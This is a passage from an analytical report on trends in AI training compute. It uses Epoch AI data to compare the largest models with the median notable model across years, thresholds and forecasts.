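|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²² | 15 |
| End of 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 18 |
| End of 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ | 5 |
| End of 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 19 |
| End of 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| September 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 17 |

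The record for training compute rises in jumps, and the threshold for entering the top ten rises as other developers follow. In 2024 no model set a record, but 15 models entered the top ten and the threshold rose almost eightfold, which reduced the ratio of the record to the threshold to 2.4. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then raised the record tenfold within seven months, while the threshold rose by less than 50%. From one year-end to the next, the threshold grew between 4.7x and 7.8x, while the record grew between 1x and 19x. Because its growth varies less, the threshold is a better guide to the pace of the leading group over a year or two, although it reacts late when a few developers pull ahead.

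Tenth place has fallen somewhat further behind the record in time. The record first passed the December 2020 threshold for tenth place about 15 months earlier, in September 2019. It first passed the September 2025 threshold about 21 months earlier, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Growth differs slightly at other ranks. The fifth-largest model as of the end of 2020 took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the fifth-largest as of September 2025 took 5.0 × 10²⁵, growth of 4.1x a year. Over that period, the largest model went from about 5 times the compute of the fifth-largest to about 10 times, because three models from 2025 were far larger than all the others. Such differences affect a comparison of two dates more than a fit to all entrants, which averages them out.

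The bar also depends on whether related models count separately. At the end of 2022, four of the ten largest models were Google's PaLM and three versions built on it. Cottier and colleagues left out further-trained versions of models already on the list, and so did Epoch AI in its analysis of China. Counting these four as one model would lower the bar for that date from 5.8 × 10²³ to 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and raise the ratio from about 5 to about 6.

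## How the number of models affects the distance from the largest to the median

The gap between a year's largest model and the median can grow just because more developers train models, even if no developer changes its plans. Each additional model is another chance of an unusually large one, while the median stays about the same if the new models resemble the old ones. Order statistics, the theory of the values at each rank in a random sample, covers this effect.

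### The expected largest of n models

Suppose that the log compute of a year's notable models follows a bell curve. On a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest of n independent draws has an expected value of

e(n) = n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. One of the n draws lands at x, and the other n − 1 all fall below it. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula for any rank. The integral has no simple solution for large n, so analysts calculate it numerically, and Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists the results for samples of up to 200.

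The mean and median of a bell curve are the same, so the expected compute gap in a year with n models is

log₁₀ G = s × e(n)

where s is the standard deviation of log compute. The table uses 1.8 OOM, the scatter around the trend for all notable models.

| Models in the year | Largest, in standard deviations above the median | In OOM | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 590 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 | 2,300 |
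| 60 | 2.32 | 4.2 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 33,000 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 4.9 | 88,000 |

Going from 20 models a year to 60 raises the expected maximum by 0.8 OOM, or 6.5-fold. Later additions raise it less: doubling the number from 20 to 40 adds 0.53 OOM, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds 0.43. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) shows that e(n) is close to (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, and ln(ln n) grows extremely slowly.

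The largest draw also varies a lot by chance. With 60 models, its standard deviation is about 0.45 for a standard normal distribution, or 0.8 OOM at a spread of 1.8 OOM. Chance can therefore move the largest draw in a single year as much as tripling the number of models would.

### How much growth this could explain

According to Epoch AI, the number of notable models with compute estimates has grown 18% a year since 2010. At that rate it triples in 6.6 years. If the increase is from 20 to 60 and raises the expected maximum by 0.81 OOM, the largest model outgrows the median by

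0.81 / 6.6 = 0.12 OOM a year

or 1.3x a year. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, compute grew 5.3x a year for the ten largest models at release and 4.1x for all notable models, and the ratio between those rates is also 1.3. The two comparisons are not the same, because the top ten is a cumulative ranking and not a yearly maximum. But the effect is clearly big enough to matter over the whole period since 2010.

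Growth in the number of models can't explain any widening since 2021, because the number added to the list each year has stopped growing. The list has 62 models from 2021 and 54 from 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI attributes most of the decline in its own counts to reporting lag, because a copy of its database from a year earlier showed a similar decline starting in an earlier year.

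A larger sample raises the expected maximum only if the extra models had a real chance of being the largest. When Epoch AI later finds more small models from a past year, the record for that year stays the same because the largest models were already in the database. The median falls, however, so more thorough searching can also widen the measured gap.

The number of models may also not be growing exponentially. For 2010 to 2024, Epoch AI's counts fit linear growth, in which the annual count rises by three or four each year, better than exponential growth (BIC of 59 against 71). When the data are extended back to 2000, exponential growth fits better. If growth is linear, tripling the count from 60 models a year would take more than 30 years and have a negligible effect on the gap.

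### The short upper tail

The bell curve overestimates the gap between the largest model and the median. For a year with about 60 models, it predicts a gap of 4.2 orders of magnitude, while the yearly gaps in Epoch AI's table are between one and three orders of magnitude.

The largest predicted model would also have been far larger than any model trained in 2024. The eight notable models from May 2024 had a median of about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. With 54 models in the year, the largest would be 4.1 OOM above that median, at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest models of 2024 used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even Grok 4, still the largest known training run, used only 5 × 10²⁶.

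The distribution of compute among the largest models can also be compared with the bell curve without using the median. The University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics* gives the expected position of every rank in samples of up to 39. Epoch AI's list has 22 models from January to September 2025, so the table below uses the values for 22 draws, with a spread of 1.8 OOM.

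| Rank in 2025 | Model | Times smaller than Grok 4 | Bell-curve prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grok 3 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 4 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 10 | 46 |
| 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 93 |
| 6 | Qwen3-Max | 33 | 170 |

Every model is much closer to the leader than predicted. A spread of 1.2 OOM would match the sixth-largest model's distance from the leader, though the top three would still be unusually close together. With that spread, the largest of 60 models would be 2.8 OOM above the median, which is within the range in Epoch AI's table. Nine months of data are not enough to determine the shape of the distribution, but the two tests agree.

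A standard deviation of 1.8 OOM thus seems to describe the lower half of the distribution better than the upper half. Very small models are common, since a peptide model that costs almost nothing to train can still set a benchmark record. The upper end has no comparable group of extreme models, plausibly because budgets and hardware limit training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster that trained Grok 3 cost $4 billion, and few companies could have paid for one ten times larger, even if enough chips and power had been available.

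Companies also watch their rivals, buy the same generation of chips and aim for a similar level of performance, so they don't choose the size of their models independently, although the formula assumes they do. This brings the largest models closer together in size than independent draws would be.

If budgets set a hard limit on training compute, extra models fall below that limit and barely raise the maximum. The 0.8 OOM gain from tripling the number of models would then be too high. The gain would be 0.54 OOM with a spread of 1.2 OOM, and close to zero with a hard limit, in which case the largest run would grow only as fast as the limit.

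Errors in the compute estimates do not explain the mismatch. They add to the measured spread of 1.8 OOM, but removing a typical error of 0.6 OOM lowers the predicted gap by only about 0.2 OOM. Errors also tend to exaggerate a yearly maximum, as they do the running maximum, and estimates for the largest models can change a lot. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. It has since more than tripled its estimate for GPT-4.5 and cut its estimate for Grok 3 by a quarter.

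Some of the crowding may come from the estimates. Epoch AI's method of inferring undisclosed compute totals from benchmark scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. It tends to place a strong model near other strong models whose compute is known. In 2024 the largest of those was Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the mid-2025 list, the inferred totals for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus were all within 6% of that figure, but the real totals could be further apart.

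### Fixed and relative thresholds

Researchers and lawmakers often define the frontier by a compute threshold instead of a rank. The threshold can be fixed, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It can also be relative, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, in which case it rises with each new record.

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly even if the number trained each year stays the same. Suppose developers release 60 models a year, the spread is 1.8 OOM, and compute grows 4.4x a year across the whole distribution. A threshold that starts 4.2 OOM above the average captures fewer than one model in the first year. Five years later, the average has risen by 3.2 OOM, and about 18 of that year's models exceed the threshold. Eventually nearly all new models exceed it, and it no longer distinguishes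 frontier models from the rest.

This has already happened at 10²³ FLOP. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models above that level in March 2024, and Epoch AI knew of at least 324 in May 2025, though better searching accounts for part of the increase. Epoch AI expects 10²⁶ FLOP, the frontier in 2025, to be average in 2030. In its central projection, compute grows 4.6x a year, or about 2,000x in five years, which implies that the average model in 2030 will be roughly 3.3 OOM below the frontier.

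In the same example with 60 models a year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest would stay roughly constant, because the threshold rises along with the models. A steady relative count therefore suggests that the shape of the distribution near the top is stable. But it gives no information about the median, as the bell curve makes clear:

| Models in the year | Second-largest, in OOM below the largest | Third-largest | Median |
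|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 39 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

With either number of models, typically only the second-largest is within one OOM of the largest. The median is 0.5 OOM further from the largest in the bigger sample, so the ratio between them is about three times as large. The median could also change for other reasons, such as a change in the number of small biology models, without affecting the number of models near the record.

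### Forecasts of the number of large models

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast both kinds of count, using data on Epoch AI's notable models from 2017 to 2023. They built scenarios for how each year's releases through 2028 would be distributed by training compute, then counted the models above each threshold. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number added rising each year. They forecast that the number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run would stay at 14 to 16 a year.

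Epoch AI published a similar forecast about a month later, with an interactive tool. Its method has four steps:

1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on its hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. Take the residuals of notable models from 2010 to 2024 around a log-linear fit, and shift and scale them so that the largest run equals 1. This gives a distribution of models as fractions of the record.
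3. Reshape the top of the distribution so that a chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the record's compute, while the total number stays the same.
4. Draw as many models from the distribution as the year should have, and count those above each threshold.

Users can change the inputs to the tool. Epoch AI's own scenarios vary three of them, with the following values for 2030:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
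|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models a year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the record | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total number above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The limits on the largest run also affect these projections. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but lowered both because training all the projected models would have taken too much electricity. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, while Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have around 100 by 2030.

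Epoch AI's median projection also has far more models near the top than a bell curve would. In that projection, a year's models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. If 39 models were at their expected positions on a bell curve with a spread of 1.8 OOM, their total would be only 1.3 times the largest.

The two forecasts use almost the same definition of a near-frontier model but disagree about how many models meet it. Epoch AI found that the number of models above a tenth of the record training compute had grown 11% a year since 2010, and projected from this trend that there would be 11 in 2030. The same trend implies six or seven in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and the median since 2010 is three models a year.

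Epoch AI's growth rates are more relevant to the compute gap than its counts. If the number of models near the record grows 11% a year and the total grows 18%, the share near the record shrinks by about 6% a year. A growing majority of notable models would then use less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A widening gap could produce this pattern, but the median could be 20 or 2,000 times smaller than the largest run with the same share near the record.

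Epoch AI also found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution from year to year, which would suggest that the gap is stable. But the shape does vary. Using the distribution from 2017 instead of 2010 changes the projected counts by up to a factor of two, so a slow drift in the median would be hard to detect. The projections can't show such a drift because they apply one historical distribution to every future year and change only its top.

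### Counts since the forecasts

Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Four of the 33 came out in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first five months of 2025. If developers kept releasing such models at the 2025 pace, the total would reach about 136 by the end of 2028, which is near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

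The relative count has been much less steady than their forecast. Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record throughout 2024, so a model needed only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be within a factor of ten of it. All 17 of that year's models on Epoch AI's list met this threshold, as did Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for a total of at least 19. Grok 3 then raised the threshold sevenfold in February 2025. From its release until September, only four models in Epoch AI's table of notable models were above the new threshold, including Grok 3. The count would be six with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for which the mid-2025 list has speculative estimates.

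These swings follow the plateaus and jumps in the record. The forecast of 14 to 16 a year falls between the two counts and may still be right on average.

Fewer models are known to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP than Epoch AI projected. Its median projection was about 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The table of notable models, which ends in September 2025, lists three (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4), and Claude Opus 4 would be a fourth. In tests on past data, the projection method missed the yearly number of new models above high thresholds by an average of 5 when forecasting two years ahead and 8.5 at five years, so a shortfall of six or seven in the first year is large but not extraordinary.

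No published count for 2026 can settle the matter. On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's page on models above 10²⁵ FLOP still had the list from mid-2025. Low counts have also become harder to interpret, because developers disclose less. Epoch AI had a numerical estimate for all four of the listed models from 2023, but none for 3 of the 17 from 2024 and 5 of the 12 from 2025. It included those eight, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of their performance and the hardware their developers had. A model without a numerical estimate can still be counted if it is clearly above a fixed threshold, but it can't be used to set a record or calculate a median.

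## Whether the gap is widening

The compute gap widened during the 2010s but has not grown steadily since. If the frontier is defined as each year's largest model, the gap was smaller in 2024 and 2025 than in any year from 2016 to 2023. Published growth rates can support the conclusion that the gap is widening, stable or closing, depending on the definition of the frontier and the years covered.

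### Pairs of growth rates

The table pairs rates from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and from Sevilla and colleagues. The ranges from Sevilla and colleagues are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. The gap widens when the yearly change is above 1x.

| Frontier group | Typical group | Frontier growth a year | Typical growth a year | Yearly change in the gap | Same period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
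| Ten largest at release, 2010 to May 2024 | All notable | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 1.3x | yes |
| Ten largest at release, 2010 to June 2020 | All notable | 6.9x (5.9x to 8.0x) | 3.2x (2.7x to 3.8x) | 2.2x | yes |
| Ten largest at release, 2018 to May 2024 | All notable, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 1.0x | no |
| Far above average (Z-score rule), 2010 to May 2024 | All notable | 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 0.9x | yes |
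| Large-scale, 2016 to early 2022 | Regular-scale | 2.2x (1.4x to 2.9x) | 4.1x (2.9x to 6.6x) | 0.5x | yes |
| Ten largest language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | Notable language models | 10.0x (8.3x to 12.0x) | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 1.0x | yes |
| Ten largest language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 0.5x | no |

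The first pair is the best evidence for a widening gap. Both rates come from the same data and years, and their intervals don't overlap. Over the 14.4 years, the total widening is

(5.3 / 4.1)^14.4 = 40

or 40-fold. That number is very sensitive to rounding, because small differences compound. Epoch AI's unrounded rates of 5.26x and 4.14x give only 31-fold. If the errors in the two rates were independent, the 90% range for the total would run from about 4-fold to 230-fold. They are not quite independent, since every frontier model is also a notable model.

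The second pair of growth rates puts the widening much earlier. With frontier compute growing 6.9x a year and typical compute 3.2x, the gap would have grown about 3,000-fold by June 2020, far more than the 40-fold over the longer period. The 1.3x yearly widening is therefore an average over two very different stretches, with frontier growth slower in the second and typical growth faster. This doesn't imply that the gap shrank sharply after June 2020, because lines fitted to different periods need not join up.

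The gap seems to have stayed constant after 2018, and Epoch AI concluded that frontier growth had slowed to match the overall trend. But the 4.1x growth rate for notable models covers the whole period from 2010. Fitting a trend with a break to both groups would give a closer comparison.

Epoch AI fitted lines with a break to both the ten largest models and all notable models. With a kink at the break, compute then grew 4.2x a year for the ten largest and 5.6x for all notable models, which would narrow the gap by 25% a year. With a jump, the rates were 4.8x and 4.6x, which would widen the gap by 5% a year. The breaks all fall in 2018, but the fits for notable models put almost no upper limit on recent growth, so neither result is strong evidence.

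In the 2022 split, the gap shrinks by almost half each year. The intervals for the two doubling times just touch, at 7.9 months. This pair is the weakest evidence about the frontier today, because its early large-scale models include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, whose compute estimates Epoch AI has since cut drastically.

Over the full seven years, training compute for the ten largest language models grew 10.0x a year, slightly faster than the 9.5x for notable language models. The rates most often quoted are that 9.5x and 5.0x for the ten largest, which suggest that the typical language model was catching up quickly. But the 5.0x starts in mid-2020 and leaves out the three years of fastest growth. A kinked line for notable language models gives 6.5x a year after September 2019, which is also faster than 5.0x, but the interval for that estimate runs from 1.5x to more than 11,000x.

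One comparison of training costs suggests that the gap is widening. *Historical Baseline*, an independent analysis of Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, found that costs since 2018 had grown 4.9x a year for models in the top ten of a one-year window and 3.1x for all 155 models with cost estimates. Two other selection rules in the same analysis gave 3.0x, which would leave the gap roughly unchanged. The 3.1x rate is imprecise because publication date explained only 27% of the variance in cost across all models.

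### The gap measured directly

Comparing each year's largest model with that year's median shows when the gap changed, which a single multi-year growth rate does not. The figures below are new calculations from Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025. In years with an even number of models, the median is the midpoint of the middle two on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Gap | 95% range |
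|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1,900 | 15 to 310,000 |
| 2017 | 20 | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 | 8 to 2,700 |
| 2018 | 24 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 6,300 | 190 to 67,000 |
| 2019 | 38 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 950 | 58 to 9,200 |
| 2020 | 32 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 330 | 79 to 10,000 |
| 2021 | 62 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 170 | 74 to 830 |
| 2022 | 59 | 1.5 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 29 to 790 |
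| 2023 | 64 | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 690 | 210 to 5,200 |
| 2024 | 54 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | 6 to 21 |
| 2025 (to September) | 22 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 120 | 45 to 230 |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in each year's median, assuming that year's models are a random sample. Each model then has an even chance of falling below the true median, so with 22 models, the true median lies between the 7th and 16th smallest about 95% of the time. In 2025, the 7th smallest is Llama 4 Maverick, at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 16th is Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

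Most of the ranges up to 2023 span more than a factor of ten and overlap, so the differences between those years may be noise. The drop in 2024 is too large to be noise, since that year's range doesn't overlap with the range for 2025 or for any year from 2018 to 2023.

The answer depends heavily on which years are compared. The gap quadrupled from 2017 to 2023 but shrank 50-fold from 2018 to 2025. A line fitted to the logarithms of all ten gaps implies that the gap shrank by about 30% a year, with a 90% interval from 7% to 48%. Without 2024 and 2025, the fitted decline is 20% a year, and the interval includes widening of up to 18% a year. The table therefore does not support steady widening since 2016, and the evidence for narrowing depends on the last two years.

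#### The low gap in 2017

The gap for 2017 is small because nobody published a very large model that year, and GNMT, from 2016, still held the record. If the frontier is defined as the largest model to date instead of the largest that year, the gap rises from 170 to 1,300 in 2017 and from 12 to 16 in 2024. The other years don't change, since each included a new record. The decline since 2016 is steeper on this measure.

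AlphaGo Zero's old estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would change 2017 even more, putting the gap at about 40,000. The median would stay the same, because AlphaGo Zero is above it with either estimate. In any series that starts in 2017 with the old figure, the gap narrows sharply, which is close to what happened in the 2022 split.

#### Widening in the 2010s

The gap was much smaller at the start of the deep learning era. From 2010 to 2013 it was 45, 2, 2 and 37, with a geometric mean of 9. From 2020 to 2023 the geometric mean was 290, a 32-fold increase, which is close to what the first pair of growth rates implies.

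Much of the widening may come from the growing number of models. The early years had between 5 and 10 notable models each, and the later ones had 32 to 64. If log compute is normally distributed, that increase alone would widen the expected gap between the largest model and the median about 13-fold with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude, and about 50-fold with one of 1.8. The observed increase lies between the two. So the largest model did move further from the median over the long run, but this could have happened without any change in how developers chose the size of their training runs.

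The ten-largest method adds a bias in the same direction, because the ordinary models that entered its ranking before 2014 steepen the frontier line.

#### The gap in years

The gap can also be expressed as the time since the largest known model first exceeded the current median. Measured from the middle of each period, the results are:

| Year | First model above that year's median | Lag in years |
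|---|---|---|
| 2017 | VGG19 (September 2014) | 2.8 |
| 2020 | AlphaGo Lee (January 2016) | 4.4 |
| 2022 | Megatron-BERT (September 2019) | 2.8 |
| 2023 | AlphaStar (October 2019) | 3.7 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.3 |
| 2025 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.2 |

The lag varies far less than the ratio, and neither has an upward trend. GPT-4, released about two years earlier, was the first known model to use as much compute as the median notable model of 2025.

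### The narrowing in 2024

Between 2023 and 2024, the gap fell from 690-fold to 12-fold, a factor of 58. Almost all of the change came from median training compute, which rose 44-fold. The largest model of 2024 used 24% less compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023.

DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a republished copy of the database, presents the 44-fold rise as a dramatic increase in the pace of scaling. The line on its chart rises from 1.5 × 10²² FLOP at the start of 2023 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ in June 2025, or about 26x a year. The median for 2025 is a tenth of the line's endpoint. After its jump in 2024, the median rose by 27%.

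Part of the jump comes from the recent list having few small models. In 2024, only 4 of the 54 models used less than 10²² FLOP, compared with 24 of 64 in 2023.

If we drop every model below 10²² FLOP from both years, the median rises 11-fold instead of 44-fold, and the gap falls from 160 to 11. On a logarithmic scale, these small models account for a little over a third of the rise in the median.

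The other is to add 26 small models to 2024, so that they make up the same share as in 2023. The median drops to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gap rises from 12 to 32, still less than a twentieth of the gap in 2023. Undoing the narrowing would take many more late additions to the database. Epoch AI would need to add about 40 small models to a list of 54 to bring the median back to its 2023 level.

The rest of the narrowing reflects what developers did in 2024, when none set a new record for training compute but many trained models with between 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023, 16 of 64 notable models had used more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while in 2024, 42 of 54 had used at least 10²⁴ FLOP.

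Repeated entries make little difference to the gap. Five of the models from 2024 are Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and four vision models built on it, all listed at 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the median. Counting them as one model changes the gap from 12 to 11.

The maximum for 2024 is also fairly reliable. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B tie for it, and Llama's compute is known. GPT-4o's developer disclosed no total, and Epoch AI estimated some undisclosed models from benchmark scores, so GPT-4o's true figure could be higher. If it were three times higher, the gap would be 36.

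### The widening in 2025

Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 widened the gap again in 2025. Each used more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the next largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 5.2 × 10²⁵. Without those three models, the gap would have been 15, almost the same as in 2024.

The result doesn't depend on any one of the three models. Removing Grok 4 leaves Grok 3 at the top and a gap of nearly 90. Even if all three used only a third of their estimated compute, the gap would be about 40, still more than three times as wide as in 2024.

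Meanwhile, the median barely changed. Nine of the 22 models came from Chinese companies and used between 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL) and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute of GPT-4.5, so a company at the frontier can also release models that keep the median low.

The gap for 2025 will probably change as Epoch AI fills in the list. Small models that become notable later will lower the median and widen the gap, while large models with undisclosed compute would raise the median if estimates became available. The tenfold widening is more striking because the list has fewer than half as many models for 2025 as for 2024, which on its own should make the largest one less extreme.

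### Language models only

Restricting the comparison to models that process language removes most of the small biology, vision and robotics models. These models made up more than a third of the list in 2023 and a sixth in 2024, and there was one in 2025. The table shows the gap among language-processing models beside two other checks.

| Year | Largest / median | Mean of five largest / median | Language models: largest / median | All models: upper quartile / lower quartile |
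|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 170 | 120 | 250 | 630 |
| 2018 | 6,300 | 1,400 | 700 | 570 |
| 2019 | 950 | 450 | 140 | 3,500 |
| 2020 | 330 | 120 | 1,200 | 310 |
| 2021 | 170 | 82 | 84 | 93 |
| 2022 | 180 | 170 | 15 | 600 |
| 2023 | 690 | 310 | 200 | 150 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 2025 | 120 | 57 | 120 | 9 |

In 2020, GPT-3 took 1,200 times as much training compute as the median notable language model. The median was only 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP because the list included many small experimental models, such as CT-MoS, which took 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. By 2022 the median had grown 700-fold, to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, while the compute of the largest model had grown only ninefold. The growth rates for language models suggest this catching-up, which was over by 2022.

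The gap among all models was 180 in 2022, twelve times the gap among language models. Most of the large models that year were language models, while image generators and protein models kept the overall median low. The overall gap can therefore change with the share of language models, even if the gap within each field stays the same.

The gap also narrowed in 2024 among language models, so the narrowing can't be mainly due to other fields disappearing from the list. The median language model used 17 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2023, and the gap fell from 200 to 9. It rose to 120 in 2025.

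From 2020 to 2025, compute grew by about 4.4x a year for the largest language model of each year and 6.9x for the median one, so the gap between them narrowed. Measured from 2022, the gap widened, because it was only 15x that year.

### The five largest models and the middle half

A single model can change the yearly maximum training compute by a factor of ten. Averaging the five largest models reduces that effect, but the largest still affects the average most. In 2025, Grok 4 accounts for 44% of the five models' total.

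The swings are smaller with this measure but go in the same direction. From 2017 to 2023 the ratio ranged from 82 to 1,400, compared with 170 to 6,300 for the maximum alone. It still fell steeply in 2024, from 310 to 11, and rose to 57 in 2025. The 2022 figure is inflated because four of the five largest entries were PaLM and models built on it. Counting those four as one would lower the ratio from 170 to about 110.

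The ratio of frontier to median training compute rose from 82 in 2021 to 310 in 2023, but in 2025 it was lower than in 2021. Between 2021 and 2023, training compute grew 4.8x a year for the five largest models and 2.5x a year for the median model.

The last column of the table gives the ratio of the 75th percentile of training compute to the 25th, so it leaves out the extremes. This ratio was 150 in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 9 in 2025.

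In 2025, a few models used far more training compute than the rest, which remained close together. Before 2024, a large gap usually came with a wide spread among all the models. The gaps in 2021 and 2025 look similar, at 170 and 120, but the middle half of the models spanned a factor of 93 in 2021 and 9 in 2025.

### Epoch AI's analysis of the spread

Epoch AI's work on how many models will pass various compute thresholds, the closest published counterpart to these figures, found no clear trend in the shape of the distribution from year to year. The yearly gaps up to 2023 are consistent with that finding, since they vary enormously and any trend is too weak to distinguish from the variation.

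Epoch AI did not publish yearly medians or quantiles and didn't need them for its projections, which pool 15 years of models into one distribution. A change confined to 2024 would have little effect on that distribution, since only about an eighth of the models are from that year.

The report does contain one sign of the narrowing. Epoch AI noted that the number of models with more than a tenth of the record compute rose rapidly from 2019 to 2024. It thought its aggressive scenario, in which 18% of each year's notable models are near the record, fit that rise better, but it chose the 18% mainly to match an earlier staff forecast. In the current table, 22 of the 54 models from 2024, or 41%, used more than a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute. From Grok 3's release to September 2025, only 4 of the 20 models in the table, or 20%, used more than a tenth of the record at the time, which is close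 to the 18% Epoch AI had assumed.

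## What undisclosed models and company spending suggest since 2025

Most developers of leading models now disclose too little for analysts to estimate training compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that half of the models in Epoch AI's data are missing from Our World in Data's compute chart because nobody could produce an estimate. Most of these are frontier models. No developer has reported total training compute for any model that has led the field, and almost none of the past year's leaders has even a rough outside estimate. The measured gap of 120 for 2025 could therefore be too high or too low, and a figure for 2026 would be even less reliable.

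### How missing totals affect each measure

| Measure | When the largest models are undisclosed | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | Stays at the last known record | Too small |
| Ten largest at release | Older models keep their places and smaller published ones can enter | Too small |
| Z-score group | The cut-off falls, so mid-sized models qualify | Too small |
| Median notable model | Too low, because models are missing from the upper half | Too large |

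The running maximum is the most sensitive to undisclosed models, because one missing model can make it wrong, while the top ten changes less. If five undisclosed models had each used more than 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by September 2025, the true threshold for tenth place would have been 5.0 × 10²⁵ instead of 3.0 × 10²⁵. But if every leading developer withholds its figures, new entrants to the top ten can come only from companies that publish, and the fitted line flattens.

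The median is weighted toward developers whose models' training compute analysts can estimate. Many of these developers release open weights, which reveal the number of parameters, so analysts need only the amount of training data to apply the usual formula, though that may also be missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes Meta and DeepSeek, two major developers of open models, as quite opaque.

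The errors can offset each other. Suppose ten undisclosed models from January to September 2025 each used more compute than Qwen3-Max, which used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding them to the 22 known models would raise the median from 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Grok 4 were still the largest model, the gap between it and the median would fall from 120-fold to 39-fold. If one of the ten had used three times as much compute as Grok 4, the gap between the largest model and the median would again be about 120-fold.

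The errors won't keep offsetting each other if frontier developers continue to withhold training compute figures. Companies that do publish them continue to scale up, which raises the measured median, while the known record stays at Grok 4's level. If the median grew 4.4x in a year, the measured gap would fall from 120x to 27x without any developer catching up. A narrower gap in the 2026 data would therefore be weak evidence that the real gap had narrowed.

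### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

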